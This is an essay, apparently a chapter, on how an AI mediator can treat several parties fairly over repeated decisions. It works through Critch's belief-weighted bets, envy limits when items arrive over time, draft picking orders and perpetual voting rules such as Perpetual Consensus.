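Models seem to keep to an arrangement better if they plan ahead. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, described a pattern of cooperation to pairs of Qwen 3.5 agents and told them to expect their partner to follow it. In rounds 190 to 200 of the Battle of the Sexes, agents that worked out their partner's strategy and compared long-term plans always followed the pattern, while agents that simply chose a move, or predicted only their partner's next move,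 never did. Kang counts both taking turns and staying with one option as cooperation in this game, so the result measures whether agents follow a plan, not whether they prefer a fair one.

On this evidence, it would be unwise to rely on two parties' AI agents to work out turn-taking on their own. A mediator can give them a plan to follow by telling them whose turn it is, and the mediator doesn't need to be good at the game to do this.

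### When both parties want the winner to gain priority

In the insurance example, P and Q agree that the coin is fair. If they instead disagreed about what would happen, they might both want a rule that gives more to whoever turns out to be right.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

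The robot can't carry out this bet if it gives Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights. With equal weights, it would look at the cake and split it, because 20 + 20 is more than 30 + 0. Unequal weights don't help, because they favour the same person whatever the colour.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how the weights have to change. He considered *Pareto-optimal* plans, which can't be made better for one party without becoming worse for another, where each party judges by its own beliefs. Every such plan maximises a weighted sum of what the parties expect. What the robot does with a red cake counts for 0.9 in Alice's expectations and 0.1 in Bob's. With equal weights, giving the cake to Alice contributes 0.9 × 30 = 27 to the sum, splitting it contributes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it to Bob contributes 0.1 × 30 = 3. The robot therefore gives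 a red cake to Alice.

More generally, a party's weight at any point is its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave beforehand to everything the mediator has observed. Suppose Nadia and Omar run a business and share an assistant that divides their engineers' time between her project and his. They start with weights of 0.5 each. Nadia thought there was a 0.9 probability that a trial customer would renew, and Omar put it at 0.3. When the customer renews, Nadia's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Omar's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1. If Nadia gave the next event a probability of 0.2 and Omar gave it 0.8, the weights become 0.09 and 0.12, and Omar moves ahead by 4 to 3.

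The assistant adjusts how much each party's interests count, using the same arithmetic as for updating beliefs on new evidence. After the customer renews, it trusts Nadia's forecasts more and also does more for her project, even in decisions that have nothing to do with customers.

Compensation would undo this. Suppose Alice and Bob will receive two cakes, the value of the two together is the sum of their separate values, and the bet concerns only the colour of the first.

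| Plan | What each expects in total |
|---|---|
| Split both cakes | 40 |
| Bet on the first cake and split the second | 47 |
| Bet on the first cake and give the loser all of the second | 30 |

Under the last plan, each of them is certain to get one whole cake, so they are no longer betting. Both would have done better to split the two cakes from the start. A mediator that automatically favours whoever lost last time takes away an option that both parties wanted.

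Critch's theorem does not count against compensating people for bad luck when they agreed on the odds, because the weights of parties with the same beliefs never change. A mediator with fixed, equal weights can still favour the loser, since another prize may be worth more to a party that has none. In the insurance example, total utility is √1 + √1 = 2 if the loser gets the second prize, but only √2 ≈ 1.41 if the winner gets it.

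The two effects can also favor different parties. Suppose Nadia has one prize, Omar has none, and her weight is three times his. Giving her the second prize scores 3 × √2 ≈ 4.24, while giving it to him scores 3 × √1 + 1 × √1 = 4, so she gets it. If her weight were only twice his, he would get it, by 3 to 2.83.

### Whether the loser would honour the bet

If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing, though he had expected 27. He may still think it was a good bet, but he now has good reason to want a different rule. Critch and Russell acknowledge that contracts like this work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after learning who won. Critch also points out that the theorem doesn't account for what each party could get by refusing to cooperate.

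The game with contests gives a rough limit on how far priority can shift. Even an extremely patient party won't accept fewer than four turns in ten, because each turn is worth 10 and a contest brings in 4 every round. If weights of 3 to 1 left Omar with one turn in four, he would average 2.5 a round and do better by starting a contest. A mediator that can't enforce its decisions should therefore limit the stakes, so that the loser still gets more by staying than by leaving. If the mediator's decisions are binding, the parties can bet more. Both might want to be bound, since neither would bet with someone free to walk away after losing.

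The mediator also has reasons not to let them bet. Alice and Bob can both expect 27 from a single cake only because at least one of them is badly mistaken. If the cake really is 90% likely to be red, the bet gives Alice 27 on average and Bob 3, for a total of 30, compared with 40 if they split the cake. A mediator that aims for good actual outcomes for the parties, and has good evidence about the colour, should share that evidence before letting them bet.

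Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, one of them may know more. If Bob has seen the baker's order, Alice should change her mind instead of betting against him. Someone might also misstate their beliefs to get better terms. Few people who start using a shared assistant would guess that it might give their interests less weight whenever their forecasts turned out wrong.

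The mediator's authority therefore depends on what the parties understood when they agreed. If Omar knowingly accepted that the partner with the better forecasts would get more of the engineers' time, his loss affects what he was owed, and premise 2 is false. The assistant should record the loss as the result of a bet, so that its usual rule of helping whoever is behind doesn't reverse it. If the assistant shifted priority to Nadia without telling Omar, he didn't agree to that bet and can reasonably ask for the time back.

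## Limiting envy when items arrive over time

Even parties that agreed to compensation in advance will want to know what it costs them. Premise 4 of the argument requires that favouring the loser now would even things out at an acceptable cost to the others. For the weekly call the cost was easy to see, because each call at the Sydney time lowered that week's ratings from 30 to 25. It is harder to work out when a mediator hands out whole items that nobody can share, such as shifts or slots on a machine, and the items turn up one at a time. (Decisions that affect everyone at once, like the time of the call, come in the next section.)

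### Slots worth 6, 4, 3 and 2

A party's *envy* of another is the amount by which it values the other's total share above its own. If Q values its own items at 6 and P's at 9, Q's envy is 3. An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody envies anybody. This is impossible when two parties both want the only item, so researchers often settle for *envy-freeness up to one item*, under which Q may envy P as long as ignoring one item in P's share would remove the envy. The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) notes that this condition can be weak, because the ignored item might be very valuable, such as a house. The *temporal* version must hold after every round, counting everything the parties have received so far.

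Suppose four machine slots come up one after another, worth 6, 4, 3 and 2 to both P and Q. The mediator could alternate between P and Q, or it could give each slot to whoever has received less value so far. The table shows the running totals, with P's first.

| Value of the slot | Alternating | To whoever has less |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6–0 | 6–0 |
| 4 | 6–4 | 6–4 |
| 3 | 9–4 | 6–7 |
| 2 | 9–6 | 8–7 |

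The four slots are worth a total of 15, so the smallest possible gap is 1. Alternation also meets the temporal condition here. Q is five points behind after the third slot, but without the slot worth 6, P would have only 3 points to Q's 4.

Alternation can do much worse than this. If the slots are worth 1, 10, 1, 10 and so on, P gets every slot worth 1, and after twenty rounds it has 10 points to Q's 100. Giving each slot to whoever has less prevents this. A party receives a slot only when it is behind or level, so afterwards it leads by at most the value of that slot. Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki (2025), in *Envious Explore and Exploit*, note that this limit holds for any number of parties that value the slots identically.

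Compensation doesn't reduce total value in this example, because the slots are worth 15 to the parties together however the mediator divides them. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible when everyone values the items alike.

*Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (Choi, Li and Teh, 2026) extended the rule to parties whose values differ only in scale. If Q rates everything at half of what P does, the mediator doubles Q's total before comparing it with P's. The rule also covers chores, so a night shift that everyone dislikes goes to whoever is doing best so far. The allocation is then envy-free up to one item after every round, and no other allocation would make one party better off without making another worse off.

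The mediator has to keep a single record for good and bad items, though. Suppose P gets a day off worth 10 and Q gets a night shift worth −10. Each allocation is envy-free up to one item by itself. Together they leave P at 10 and Q at −10, and Q would still be 10 points behind if we ignored either the day off or the shift.

### When helping the loser hurts both parties

Compensation can go badly wrong when the parties want different things. The next table adapts an example from *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations* (Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2023). The mediator gives the first slot to P and every later slot to whichever party envies the other more.

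| Slot | Worth to P | Worth to Q | Goes to | P's envy afterwards | Q's envy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | P | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | Q | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | P | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | Q | 14 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | P | 13 | 23 |

Each time, the mediator compensates the more envious party with a slot it hardly wants, which the other party then envies. After five slots, P has 7 points and Q has 2. If the mediator had given each of the last four slots to whoever valued it more, P would have had 25 and Q 20, and neither would have envied the other. Compensation has reduced the total value by four-fifths and made both parties more envious.

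The rule fails because it depends on who is envious but not on how much the slot would help. Giving every slot to whoever values it most can also fail. If each slot is worth 10 to P and 5 to Q, P gets them all, and after ten slots Q has nothing and envies P by 50. An equal split would remove the envy but lower the total value from 100 to 75.

*How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* (Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2018) describes a better way to use the record. The mediator assigns each party's envy of each other party a penalty that rises exponentially with the envy, then gives each item to whichever party makes the total penalty smallest. A very envious party still gets some priority, but giving it an item it barely wants does little to reduce its penalty, while withholding that item from someone who badly wants it adds a lot to theirs. For the five slots in the table, with the penalty's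 steepness set as the paper specifies for a series of that length, this rule gives each of the last four slots to whoever values it more.

### What a mediator can promise without knowing the future

A mediator that knows nothing about later items can give each item, as it arrives, to a party chosen at random. Benadè and colleagues proved that with n parties and T items, each worth at most 1, the largest envy is on average at most a constant times √(T log T / n).

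With two parties, a coin toss does worst when both value every item at 1, as with the mother's treats. The average gap then grows from about 8 after 100 tosses to about 80 after 10,000, while envy per round falls from 0.08 to 0.008. Researchers call this *vanishing envy*, although someone who is 80 shifts worse off may still feel envious.

A mediator that keeps a record can't guarantee much less envy than a coin toss, which ignores the past, if an opponent chooses what each item is worth after seeing who got the last one. Suppose the first slot is worth 1 to both parties and goes to P. The opponent makes the second worth 1 to P but only 0.9 to Q. If the mediator gives it to Q as compensation, they have one slot each, but Q still envies P by 0.1. If the opponent repeats this ten times and the mediator compensates Q every time, each party ends up with ten slots, but Q envies P by 1, as much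 as if it were a whole slot behind.

The mediator could let P get several slots ahead before it turns to Q. The opponent responds by making each further slot worth a little less to Q than the one before, in ever smaller steps. Each exchange then leaves a smaller shortfall, but Q is already envious because P has so many more slots. If the mediator favours Q first, the opponent does the same to P. Benadè and colleagues proved that even under the best compromise, envy grows nearly as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so no rule can guarantee much less envy than tossing a coin.

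Few mediators will face anyone so determined, but earlier allocations can change how much the parties value later items even without malice. For example, a research group that got the last slot may have an experiment under way, and so need the next slot slightly more than the group still waiting.

The mediator can do far better if the opponent must fix the whole sequence in advance, knowing the mediator's method but not how its random draws will come out. For this case, *Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2025) proves that some method will, with high probability, keep envy to a constant times √(log T), where T is the number of rounds, and that essentially nothing better is possible. Going from 100 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 100 but √(log T) by only about 1.7.

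Envy is easier still to limit when each party's value for each item is an independent draw from the same distribution. For this case, Halpern and colleagues found a method that will very probably keep envy below a fixed limit, however long the series. For most of the series, it gives each item to whoever values it most and lets envy build up. It then reduces that envy over roughly the last √T × log T items, where T is the total number of items, by favouring parties that others envy least. Ignoring constant factors, this final stretch is about 9% of a series of 10,000 items and 1.4% of a series of a million.

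This method compensates only at the end, so it sacrifices value in only a small share of the rounds. It would suit a scheduler that knows how long the series will last and whose users will all stay.

### Half the value, to be safe

Suppose a machine has 100 slots. The first fifty are worth 1 each to P and 0.1 each to Q, and the last fifty are worth 0.1 each to P and 1 each to Q. If P takes the first fifty and Q takes the rest, each gets a total value of 50, compared with 27.5 if they divide each half equally.

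The first plan is better, but it is risky for a mediator that can't see the last fifty slots in advance. If those slots turned out worthless to both parties, P would have all the useful ones and Q would envy P by 5. In a series ten times as long, Q's envy would be 50, so envy per round would not shrink toward zero as the series grew. To guarantee that it does, the mediator must divide the first half almost equally. P and Q had a similar problem with their weekly machine hours when they insisted on equality every week.

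Benadè and colleagues generalized this example. With n parties, any method that guarantees vanishing envy will, for some sequences of items, leave every party with hardly more than 1/n of what another allocation would have given it. This holds even when the opponent has to fix the sequence in advance. Random allocation already secures 1/n, so a mediator that needs a guarantee for every possible future can't improve on it by this measure with a more sophisticated method.

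A mediator can avoid the trade-off if it knows what kinds of items to expect and how often. It can work out in advance each party's share of each kind, for example by Nash's rule, and then use those shares as each party's odds of getting an item when it arrives. P and Q would each get nearly all the slots that suit them. A refined version of this method by Benadè and colleagues guarantees that no other allocation would be better for someone and worse for nobody. It also ensures that the parties are either free of envy, with high probability, or envy each other by no more than one item. The total value may still be below the maximum, because Nash's rule gives something to a party that values everything less.

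How much is lost by equalising depends heavily on how predictable the items are. A laboratory that shares out the same microscope every week can estimate demand for each slot from last year's bookings. A food bank, the standard example in this research, often has to take whatever arrives and give it away before it spoils.

### Knowing what will arrive

A mediator that knows exactly which items will arrive, as when a hospital publishes its shifts for the next six months, may be able to keep the parties' shares fair throughout. *Two Fish with One Net* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2026) proves that for any known sequence there is an allocation under which envy never exceeds a constant times the number of parties, however many items arrive. With two parties, the mediator can treat each item as a pair of values, which it adds to a running sum if P gets the item and subtracts if Q does. A theorem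 from 1981 guarantees that some choice of additions and subtractions keeps the running sum small at every point.

Envy-freeness up to one item is stricter and harder to maintain. *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* (Choi and Li, 2026) summarizes earlier results. A mediator who knows in advance what will arrive can always satisfy the condition after every round if there are two parties, but some sequences make this impossible with three or more. Choi and Li add that deciding whether a given sequence allows it is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast on every large case.

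One exception is when only two kinds of item ever arrive, such as weekday and weekend shifts. The mediator can then pass one kind round the staff in a fixed order and the other in the reverse order. Choi and colleagues proved that this satisfies the condition after every shift, for any number of people, even if the mediator doesn't know which shifts will come later.

A still stricter condition is envy-freeness up to *any* item, under which neither party may prefer the other's share even after we ignore the least valuable item in it. Choi and Li (2026) prove in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Structured Constraints* that no method can guarantee this after every round, or even come within a fixed fraction of it. In one version of their example, three items are worth 1, 1 and 11 to both parties. After the second item, P and Q must have one each. Whoever gets the third then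 has 12, or 11 without the smaller item, while the other party has 1.

The fairest final result would give one party the item worth 11 and the other both small items. But giving both small items to the same party would be unfair after round two. Requiring the running totals to be fair after every round can therefore conflict with requiring fairness over the whole series, even when everyone knows which items are coming.

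Even with full knowledge, ensuring equality can reduce the total value. The survey *Fair Division* (2020) reports a result on the *price of envy-freeness*, which is the highest possible total value divided by the highest total that leaves nobody envious. Among problems where an envy-free allocation exists, the worst-case price with n parties is at least about (3n + 7)/9. For thirty parties that is more than 10, so ruling out all envy could lose around nine-tenths of the value. Typical offices should do much better.

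A mediator that doesn't know which items will arrive later can sometimes wait to see more of them before allocating any. Benade and colleagues showed in the 2018 paper that if items arrive in batches, the guaranteed limit on envy grows with the square root of the number of batches rather than the number of items. A scheduler that allocates 25 slots at a time would divide 10,000 slots into 400 batches. In their study of scheduling, Choi and Li found that when the same set of items arrives every round, being able to delay allocation for half as many rounds as there are parties is enough to keep everyone envy-free up to one item. Such delays are not, in general, enough to guarantee the stricter condition.

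### Moving items that someone already has

In the table where compensation hurt both parties, P finished with slots 1, 3 and 5, and Q with slots 2 and 4. If they have not used the slots yet, they can swap them. The swap recovers all of the lost value, raising P's total from 7 to 20 and Q's from 2 to 25, and neither envies the other any more.

A well-known procedure called *envy-cycle elimination* uses such exchanges systematically. The mediator gives each new item to someone whom nobody envies. If everyone is envied, there must be a circle in which each party envies the next, and the mediator gives each party in the circle the share it envied. This makes all of them better off and leaves somebody unenvied, who can take the next item. As Amanatidis and colleagues explain, the result is envy-free up to one item whichever item the mediator hands out next, so the mediator doesn't need to know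 which items will arrive later.

The mediator can also revise a single earlier decision. In an example from the second of Choi and Li's papers, both parties want the first item, and only P wants the second. Suppose the mediator gives the first to P. When the second arrives, giving it to Q would waste it, but giving it to P would leave Q with nothing. The mediator therefore moves the first item to Q and gives the second to P. Choi and Li proved that such backtracking can satisfy the stricter condition after every round, provided that each party simply wants an item or doesn't, and that at least one party wants each item.

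Larger changes may need many exchanges, and the parties might object to the allocations along the way. Manurangsi and Suksompong showed that if two allocations give each party the same number of items, some shortest series of exchanges between them never raises the largest envy by more than a constant times n². But even if nobody is envious at the start or the end, every route may pass through allocations where someone would still be envious after ignoring a few items.

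These methods work only on items that nobody has used yet. Even then, moving a booking disrupts the plans people have made around it, which the models don't account for.

### Compensation by going later, or by picking first

A mediator that can't change what there is to hand out may still be able to change the order in which the parties take part. Ben-Porat and colleagues studied systems such as navigation apps, where early users try out options and later users benefit from what the system learns. In their running example, two options are each equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. The first user gets option 1. The second user also gets option 1 if it is worth at least 0.5, and gets option 2 otherwise. The first user averages 0.5 and the second averages 0.625.

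If the same person always goes first, she falls behind by an average of an eighth of a point per round, or 10 points after 80 rounds. Under a random order, the gap grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. If the system can nudge users into a different order, expected envy stays below a limit that depends on the number of users and the strength of the nudge, but not on the number of rounds. Changing the order doesn't reduce total value, since the pair's combined average is 1.125 points per round whoever goes first. Capping envy by changing the recommendations themselves does reduce it. In one simple setting, a method that never let envy exceed 1 achieved almost half of the possible gain in value over a method with no envy.

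Picking order can also make up for an unequal number of items. In *Who Picks First?*, Chernulich and Yenmez (November 2026) proposed that people who receive fewer items should pick earlier. In their example, three fans, Alice, Bob and Carol, share tickets for seven matches. Two must get two tickets and one must get three. All three rank the matches the same way, from 1 (the best) to 7.

| Method | Order of picks | Alice | Bob | Carol |
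|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order every round | A B C, A B C, A | 1, 4, 7 | 2, 5 | 3, 6 |
| Reversed every round | A B C, C B A, A | 1, 6, 7 | 2, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Fewer tickets, earlier picks | A B C, B A C, C | 1, 5 | 2, 4 | 3, 6, 7 |

Under the first two methods, Alice gets both the first pick and the extra ticket. Under the third, which Chernulich and Yenmez call the *block-snake draft*, Carol gets the extra ticket, and the other two pick before her in each of the first two rounds. Alice and Bob each prefer their better ticket to Carol's best, and their other ticket to her second best. Someone with fewer items therefore doesn't envy a larger share once we ignore any one item in it.

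The proposal also limits how far priority can accumulate. Among people who receive the same number of items, nobody is owed the advantage of an early pick, so whoever gets the better item at one step must get the worse one at the next. Alice's first ticket is better than Bob's (1 against 2), so Bob's second is better than hers (4 against 5). Alice and Bob may keep their priority over Carol from round to round, because her extra ticket remains an advantage. Chernulich and Yenmez proved that, under some basic conditions, the block-snake draft is the only method that provides this compensation, this limit, and envy-freeness up to one item.

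The draft uses only rankings, so it can compensate too much or too little. If the tickets are worth 7 points down to 1, Alice and Bob get 10 each and Carol only 8, despite her extra ticket. If they are worth 9 down to 3, all three get 14. If they are worth 16 down to 10, Alice and Bob get 28 each and Carol gets 35. The draft only redistributes value, because the total in each case is the same however the tickets are divided. A mediator that knew roughly how much the matches were worth could check whether Alice and Bob's early picks fairly made up for having one fewer ticket.

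More seriously, the draft gives people a reason to misstate what they want. Suppose P and Q are dividing four slots and pick in the order P, Q, Q, P. P's ranking is Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, and Q's is Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Monday. If P honestly takes Monday first, Q takes Tuesday and Wednesday, and P is left with Thursday. But if P takes Tuesday first, Q takes Wednesday and Thursday, and P still gets Monday. Chernulich and Yenmez proved that once at least two people receive more than one item, every draft that is envy-free up to one item sometimes rewards this kind of misstatement. Letting each person take all their items in one turn, with those who get fewer going first, would remove that incentive. But then Alice would take the two best tickets, Bob the next two, and Carol the three worst.

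Chernulich and Yenmez don't consider repeated seasons, noting that the extra ticket could rotate from one season to the next. An AI mediator that runs the draft every year would have to decide whether to rotate the ticket or compensate people with earlier picks in the same season. If Alice and Bob picked early this season because Carol had an extra ticket, they have already been compensated, and Carol could fairly complain if the mediator favoured them again next season for the same missing ticket.

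## Giving more weight to those who were outvoted

A mediator that hands out slots can give the next one to whoever has had fewer. It can't do that with the weekly call, because all five colleagues have to attend at the same time. To compensate the Sydney colleagues, it has to let them win a vote they would otherwise lose, and the obvious way is to give their votes more weight.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) points out that a fixed 51% of voters who always agree can win every decision. The paper aims to give each group control over a share of the decisions roughly equal to its share of the voters. For the weekly call, that means holding three calls in five at the London time and two at the Sydney time.

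### Weights that fall with each win

Lackner's *Perpetual Voting* (2020) introduced a family of voting rules that take account of earlier results. In each round, every voter approves one or more options, and the option whose supporters have the largest total weight wins. One of the simplest rules gives each voter a weight of 1/(1 + s), where s is the number of earlier rounds won by an option the voter approved. These weights change as results come in, unlike the priority weights that Yang and colleagues fixed in advance for their AI agents.

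| Week | Weight of each London vote | Weight of each Sydney vote | London total | Sydney total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | London |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Sydney |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1 | London |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

If London wins the tie, Sydney wins week five by 1 to 0.75. If Sydney wins the tie, London wins week five by 1 to 0.67. Either way, London has three wins after five weeks and Sydney has two, and the pattern then repeats.

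After ten weeks, each London colleague has 60 points and each Sydney colleague has 50, compared with 80 and 30 under majority voting. Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends on what the colleagues have an equal claim to. If they have an equal claim to a say in the decision, the gap is fair, because London's six wins divided among three people and Sydney's four divided among two both come to two wins per person. But if they have an equal claim to a free evening, as seemed plausible earlier, each colleague should get five convenient calls, and this rule compensates Sydney too little.

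The rule also treats every win as equal. In a household, winning the vote on tonight's dinner would reduce a person's future weight as much as winning the vote on the summer holiday. And the rule doesn't distinguish a neglected preference from a bad idea. If one of five housemates keeps voting to stop paying the electricity bill, the others' combined weight falls from 4 to 2, then to 1.33, 1 and 0.8, so the lone housemate wins by the fifth vote at the latest. Lackner accepts that including minorities may not be desirable in high-stakes political decisions where some views are harmful. A mediator should therefore rule out unacceptable options before anyone votes.

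### Three requirements

Lackner proposed three tests for such rules. The first is *simple proportionality*. If n people vote n times on the same options, and each person always approves the same single option, then each option must win as many times as it has supporters. If three of five colleagues support London and two support Sydney, London must win three of the five calls and Sydney two.

Second, a decision everyone agrees on should not affect any other decision. Otherwise, whoever sets the agenda could influence contested votes by adding easy ones.

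The 1/(1 + s) rule fails this test badly. Suppose the team also makes two unanimous decisions every week, perhaps about the agenda for the call, and each counts as a win for all five people. After one week, each London colleague has three wins and each Sydney colleague has two, so London wins the second call by 0.75 to 0.67. After two weeks they have six and four, and London wins again. The wins stay in a ratio of three to two, and Sydney never gets a call at the time it wants.

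The third test, *bounded dry spells*, requires a limit on how many times in a row anyone can lose, and that limit may depend only on the number of voters. The 1/(1 + s) rule fails this test too. If the team first made a hundred unanimous decisions and then voted only on the call, London would win about fifty calls in a row. More unanimous decisions would produce a longer losing streak, so there is no limit.

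The table compares six rules. Perpetual Equality gives priority to the voters with the fewest wins. Perpetual Reset adds 1 to a voter's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. *Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) adapts Perpetual Phragmén from an older voting method. Under this rule, each decision adds a load of 1, shared among the supporters of the winning option, and the option that wins is the one that leaves its supporters with the lowest running load.

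| Rule | London and Sydney wins in ten weeks | Simple proportionality | Unaffected by unanimous decisions | Limits losing streaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10 and 0 | No | Yes | No |
| Weight of 1/(1 + s) | 6 and 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Perpetual Equality | 5 and 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Perpetual Reset | 5 and 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Phragmén | 6 and 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perpetual Consensus | 6 and 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

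According to Lackner, Perpetual Consensus passes all three tests. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. After each decision among five people, the winning option's supporters lose a total of 5, split equally, and then everyone gains 1. When London wins the first call, the three London colleagues lose 5/3 each and end up at 1/3, while the two Sydney colleagues rise to 2. Sydney therefore wins the second call by 4 to 1. London wins the third by 4 to 1, Sydney the fourth by 3 to 2, and London the fifth by 5 to 0. Everyone is then back at 1.

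A unanimous decision usually leaves the weights unchanged, because each person loses 1 and gains 1. But the rule as Lackner defines it seems to allow an exception, because voters whose weight is zero or less don't lose anything. The Sydney colleagues are at exactly zero before the fifth call. A unanimous decision then would put everyone back at 1, and Sydney would win the sixth call instead of waiting for the seventh. A mediator can avoid this by not adjusting the weights when everyone agrees.

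The limits on losing streaks are also fairly loose. In a group of five, Perpetual Reset guarantees that nobody loses more than seven times in a row, and Perpetual Consensus guarantees no more than nine. In a group of twenty, the limits are 37 and 114. If the group votes weekly, 114 losses in a row would take more than two years. These are worst cases, and Lackner left open whether the true limit for Perpetual Consensus is lower.

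Lackner and Maly found that a rule can pass at most one of the three tests if its weights depend only on how often a voter has won, or only on how often a voter has lost. Such a count ignores when the wins happened, so someone who won often last year may have to lose for a very long time this year. This is inconvenient because people have to understand why they lost, and a simpler rule would be easier to explain.

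Passing the tests doesn't make a rule good. Lackner and Maly give the example of a rotating dictator, where voters take turns deciding alone. This rule is proportional in the simple cases, and nobody in a group of five loses more than four times in a row. But the person whose turn it is could choose an option that the other four hate over one that all five would accept.

Rules that are proportional in the long run can still differ in the short run. Suppose five of ten colleagues always want the same slot, and the other five each want a different one. Perpetual Phragmén gives the united five their slot in each of the first four weeks, whereas Perpetual Consensus gives it to them in only two of those weeks. After ten weeks under either rule, the united five have won five times and each of the others has won once.

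When each person always wants the same thing, as here, Phragmén guarantees a group at least its proportional share, rounded down, while Consensus guarantees that no group gets more than its share, rounded up. Lackner and Maly (2023), in *Proportional Decisions in Perpetual Voting*, extended the comparison to changing preferences and concluded that the two rules satisfy incompatible kinds of proportionality. For a team whose members may leave at any time, Consensus looks safer in this example, because the five with unusual preferences don't all have to wait a month.

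### How many losses a mediator can prevent

A voter who never has a long losing streak can still lose most of the time. Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025), in *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, asked whether a mediator can keep everyone's total number of losses small. A mediator can't do this for the weekly call, because a London colleague and a Sydney colleague never approve the same slot, so one of them must lose at least half the calls.

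The prospects are better when the same people rarely clash. With two options, the *conflict number* C is the largest number of rounds in which any one pair of voters has no option that both approve. (With k options, it covers groups of up to k voters.) Over T rounds, Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that some method keeps each person's losses to about

T^(1 − 1/k) × C^(1/k),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For two options this is √(TC). If C stays the same, a hundred times as many rounds lead to only about ten times as many losses, and no method can guarantee slower growth.

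The proof doesn't provide a practical method, because finding one would mean working through every way the votes could go. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also give a practical rule, which multiplies a voter's weight by a number slightly above 1 after each loss, then picks the option that adds least to the total weight. With two options, multiplying the number of rounds by 100 multiplies the rule's limit by about 22.

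Under majority voting, the same person can lose again and again. Suppose a large group eats together every week, and one member, Kim, will only eat pizza. Each week, a different pair of members will only eat curry, and everyone else is happy with either. Curry wins by one vote each week, so after ten weeks Kim has lost ten times without clashing with anyone more than once.

More surprisingly, always helping whoever has lost most can be nearly as bad. Suppose that in the first week Joe wants only pizza, Kim wants only curry, and the others don't mind. The group has pizza, so Kim loses. In the second week, Kim wants only pizza, Joe doesn't mind, and everyone else wants only curry. Kim has lost most often, so the group has pizza again and everyone except Joe and Kim loses. If two of the people who just lost then take the roles of Joe and Kim, and so on, somebody ends up losing in half of all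 the weeks. Here, too, no pair clashes more than once.

The practical rule avoids this because one loss adds only a little weight to Kim's vote, and many people want curry. The exponential penalties for envy in the last section similarly give priority to whoever is behind, but not regardless of how much the others lose.

### Voters who miss a round

All these rules assume that everyone votes every time. If a Sydney colleague goes on leave for four weeks and the assistant treats her as having approved nothing, it records four losses for her. Under Perpetual Consensus, her weight rises by 1 each week and is never reduced for a win, so she returns with more say than the colleagues who stayed up for the late calls.

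*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulated this problem 100 times with 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. When some voters were absent, the longest losing streaks grew under all the perpetual rules tested. Influence became more unequal under Perpetual Consensus but more equal under Perpetual Phragmén. Majority voting was sometimes fairer with absences, because the minority could win when enough of the majority stayed away.

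The proposed remedy is an *artificial delegate* for each voter, a program that votes only when that person is absent. It learns from the person's past approvals how much they care about features such as cost, and predicts which new options they would approve. With delegates, losing streaks and inequality of influence typically stayed close to their levels under full turnout until voters were missing about half the rounds. Beyond that point, the delegates had too few real votes to learn from.

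The simulation favored the delegates because voters had fixed tastes and judged each option by a weighted sum of its features, which is what the delegates were built to learn. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences change. They also compared delegates with only one alternative, treating absent voters as approving nothing. They didn't test the simpler remedy of freezing an absent voter's weight, so the study doesn't show whether delegates do better than that.

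Freezing seems right for the colleague on leave, who loses nothing because she misses the late calls as well as the votes. But if she misses a vote and still has to join the 9 p.m. call, the assistant should record that as a loss. The assistant doesn't need a sophisticated delegate to know she would have preferred a morning call.

### Mixing the average with the least satisfied member

Approval votes don't reveal how strongly people feel. Systems that recommend films or restaurants to groups usually work with ratings instead, and some of them also take account of the last round. The survey by Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika (2021), in *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations*, covers a rule for groups that come back repeatedly. It aims to satisfy the group as a whole while keeping its members about equally satisfied. Each option's score is

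(1 − α) × average rating + α × rating from whoever was least satisfied last time,

where α is the gap between the most and least satisfied members in the last round, on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone was equally satisfied, only the average counts. The wider the gap, the more the score depends on the least satisfied person.

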